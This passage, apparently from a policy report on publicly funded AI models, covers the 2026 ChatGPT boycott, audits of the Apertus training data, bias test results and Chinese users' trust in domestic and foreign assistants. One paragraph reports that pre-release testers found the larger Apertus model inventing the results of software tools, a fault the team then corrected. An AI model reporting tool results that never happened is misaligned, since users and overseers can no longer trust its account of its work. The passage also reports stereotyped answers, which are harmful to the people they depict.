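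A bigger wave followed at the end of February. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted, but this didn't prevent the backlash. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before.

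Later figures show a smaller change that mostly lasted. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March to 2.91 per cent, then slipped to 2.66 per cent in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026). Epoch AI put Claude's share at 3.0, 4.4 and 4.3 per cent in successive US polls. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that losing 10 million weekly users would have reduced ChatGPT's total by only about 1 per cent.

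The boycott shows that some people will change assistants because they dislike what a maker does. It doesn't show that they would accept worse answers, because Claude was about as good as ChatGPT. The campaign directed people to Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, all of them commercial. Tom's Guide thought switching no longer meant giving up capability, and many people were also leaving because they thought ChatGPT's writing had got worse. Users also lost little by switching because they could take their chat histories with them, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?*

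Users gave up almost nothing by moving to Claude, so under the choice rule even a weak objection to OpenAI could be enough to make them switch. A similar scandal could help a public model that was almost as good as its rivals. We can learn little from the boycott about a model two years behind, except that even strong public anger led only a small share of ChatGPT's users to leave.

### Who has looked inside Apertus

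People can trust an open model without inspecting it themselves if they believe someone competent has done so. No one person could read all of its training data. A full-time reader at 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus.

Auditors can search the data or check a sample instead. A random sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly reveal a problem that affects one document in 1,000, but would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing one that affects one in a million, such as a leaked medical file.

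Outsiders have examined Apertus's documentation more thoroughly than its data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored the five summaries they could find in January 2026 against 242 criteria. Apertus came first, with 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness. None of the major commercial developers had published a summary. But Blankvoort and colleagues judged how well the summaries describe the data and didn't audit the data itself. The EU could begin enforcing the rule in August 2026, so Apertus's lead may shrink.

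The first technical report from EPFL and its partners lists related research on the effects of opt-outs, on memorisation and on ways to index the training data. This research makes the data easier to check, though work from within the project can't replace an independent audit. A month before the release of version 1.5, the team also let 15 outside organisations test the model. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found a fault that made the larger model invent the results of software it was supposed to use, and the team corrected it. Outside scrutiny helped here, but the testers were checking whether the model was ready to use, and a company with a closed model could invite similar tests.

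Open data doesn't always explain a model's behaviour either. Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker, particularly in languages with few speakers. The developers searched the data from the later rounds of training and found no other company's identity in it. They suspect that text written by other AI models influenced Apertus in a less obvious way, but publishing the data has not yet been enough to find the cause. The mistake is awkward for developers who ask people to trust the model because of who made it.

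Openness didn't prevent bias in Apertus. When journalists asked the model to describe a single person who worked in engineering and played video games, it produced a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. It described a cleaner with three children as a Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* found stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers too. Bettina Messmer, one of Apertus's main developers, said the team had filtered the training data but that the first version didn't specifically address gender inclusivity.

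A handful of prompts can't show how common such answers are. On BBQ, a standard test of whether a model relies on stereotypes, the larger Apertus improved from 69 to 81 per cent with version 1.5, the best score of the seven models that Xu and colleagues compared. The smaller one scored 68 per cent, below the 75 per cent of a similarly sized Qwen model whose training data nobody outside Alibaba can inspect. Good provenance evidently doesn't guarantee fairer answers. Openness offers a better chance of finding out why a model is biased, but that helps only if someone has the money and skill to look and the developers act on what they find.

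### Users who distrust their own state

For some people, public ownership is a reason to avoid a model. One Shanghai interviewee, a graduate student, normally used DeepSeek because she suspected the American government might see what she typed into ChatGPT. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer complained that Chinese assistants gave stock answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT named specific ones.

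*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of Chinese users. It measured cognitive trust, which is roughly a belief that the assistant is competent and reliable, and affective trust, which is an emotional bond:

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low trust in institutions | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in institutions | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
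| Affective trust, low trust in institutions | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective trust, high trust in institutions | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Being domestic gave DeepSeek almost no advantage among people with little trust in institutions. Among those with more trust, being domestic added over twice as much to affective trust as to cognitive trust, which again suggests that a model's origin affects how people feel about it more than what they think of its answers. DeepSeek is a private company, so a model built by the state might depend even more on trust in institutions.

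Democratic governments may face distrust too. In the countries where half or more of the population lacks confidence in the government's use of AI, knowing that the state made a chatbot could put off as many people as it attracts. In the choice rule, V would then be negative for many users, who might not choose a public model even if it were slightly better than ChatGPT. The people who most need advice about benefits, debts or residence permits may also have the most reason to worry about who reads their questions.

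Governments can reduce this problem by paying for a model that outsiders can inspect and letting someone other than its maker run it. People who don't want a state agency to see their questions can use Apertus through a private company such as Proton, or run the smaller version on their own computers.
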